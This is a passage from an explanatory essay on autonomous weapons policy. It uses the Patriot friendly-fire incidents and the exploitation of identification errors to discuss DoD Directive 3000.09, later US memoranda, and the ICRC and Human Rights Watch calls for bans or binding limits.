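The remaining problem was the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. In the ISO scheme the failure was a known unsafe scenario, so a better search for unknown ones would not have helped.

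The operation was so large that even rare errors were likely to occur. The board estimates that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the region had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the two mistaken firings would be one per million observations. The Army would have needed about three million error-free observations to show in advance that the rate was no higher than that.

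The Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of eleven. The rate per observation describes the same events, and it is low enough that tests could miss the problem. The 18% is more useful to a crew deciding whether to trust the system when it is about to fire.

The board recommended giving crews more control and setting up protected corridors for returning aircraft. More crew control has a drawback, because the automatic operation was meant for attacks that come too fast for people to handle. The board expected aircraft and missiles to attack at the same time in future wars, when crews would need to be both fast and careful.

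### An enemy who looks for the gaps

The Patriots fired on friendly aircraft without any enemy deception, but a capable enemy would try to cause such mistakes. Suppose a weapon's software correctly identifies 999 of 1,000 kinds of object, but mistakes a tank under a striped tarpaulin for a lorry. In tests that include each kind equally often, it is right 99.9% of the time. An enemy that discovers the mistake can put a striped tarpaulin over every tank, and the weapon will mistake them all for lorries.

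An enemy also has strong reasons to change how often each situation occurs, which makes estimates based on past encounters unreliable. A friendly team can play the enemy in exercises, but its members may share the designers' assumptions, and they have less at stake than people whose lives depend on finding a weakness.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), addresses predictability mainly through testing, limits on use and review:

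- Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt.
- The weapon must complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further human input.
- Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before use. They must do so again if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval.
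- The armed forces must monitor for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests.

A similar rule at ispace might have sent the lander back for review when the landing site changed. The directive does exempt some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, if the systems target objects rather than people. This exemption probably covers many uses of a system like the Patriot, although the testing rules still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

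The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. It asks developers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not to the lowest possible one. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the limit on area is new, but that the earlier version said testing and training would "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, a stronger requirement than "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts. It also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

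Some of these rules may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is a worthwhile aim, but testing for it requires specifying the circumstances, as Alderson and Doyle's definition implies.

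Military planners also expect AI to initiate more actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them, and raises the possibility that the speed of future wars will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The Patriot crews also supervised their system, but they had learned to trust its software.

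### Limits or a prohibition

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade. In a 2023 report, the group of government experts leading the talks said states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its use. In November of that year, the participating countries asked the group to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

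The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human to approve each attack. Supporters of this approach argue that testing, review and limits on use make a ban unnecessary, and they worry about giving up weapons that rivals will build anyway. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, called its basic approach sound before the 2023 revision.

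The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules. In 2021 it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended effective human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use (such as only where no civilians are present). Human Rights Watch (2023) also wants a treaty that combines prohibitions and regulations. Until then, it urges the United States to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organisations are calling for regulation or a ban.

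The two positions overlap, even though the ICRC calls for a ban. Under the directive, a weapon should not normally enter service unless it meets the standard of sufficient confidence, and the ICRC would prohibit any weapon whose effects are not sufficiently predictable. Neither side gives a number for "sufficient". They disagree mainly about whether a government may judge its own weapons and make exceptions in an emergency.

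Limits on time and area alone would probably not have prevented the Patriot incidents, because the batteries were defending their assigned areas and the friendly aircraft had good reason to be there. A ban on unpredictable weapons would have required someone to decide whether the Patriot was unpredictable. It might have been predictable enough under heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, but not in the crowded skies over Iraq. The protected corridors the board proposed are a more promising kind of limit, because they address a specific danger in a specific place.

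The argument that limits and testing are enough depends on mostly secret evidence. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive or to which weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials' confidence in a weapon is justified. A treaty would face a similar problem unless it gave inspectors access to software and test results, since two weapons that look identical can choose their targets in different ways.
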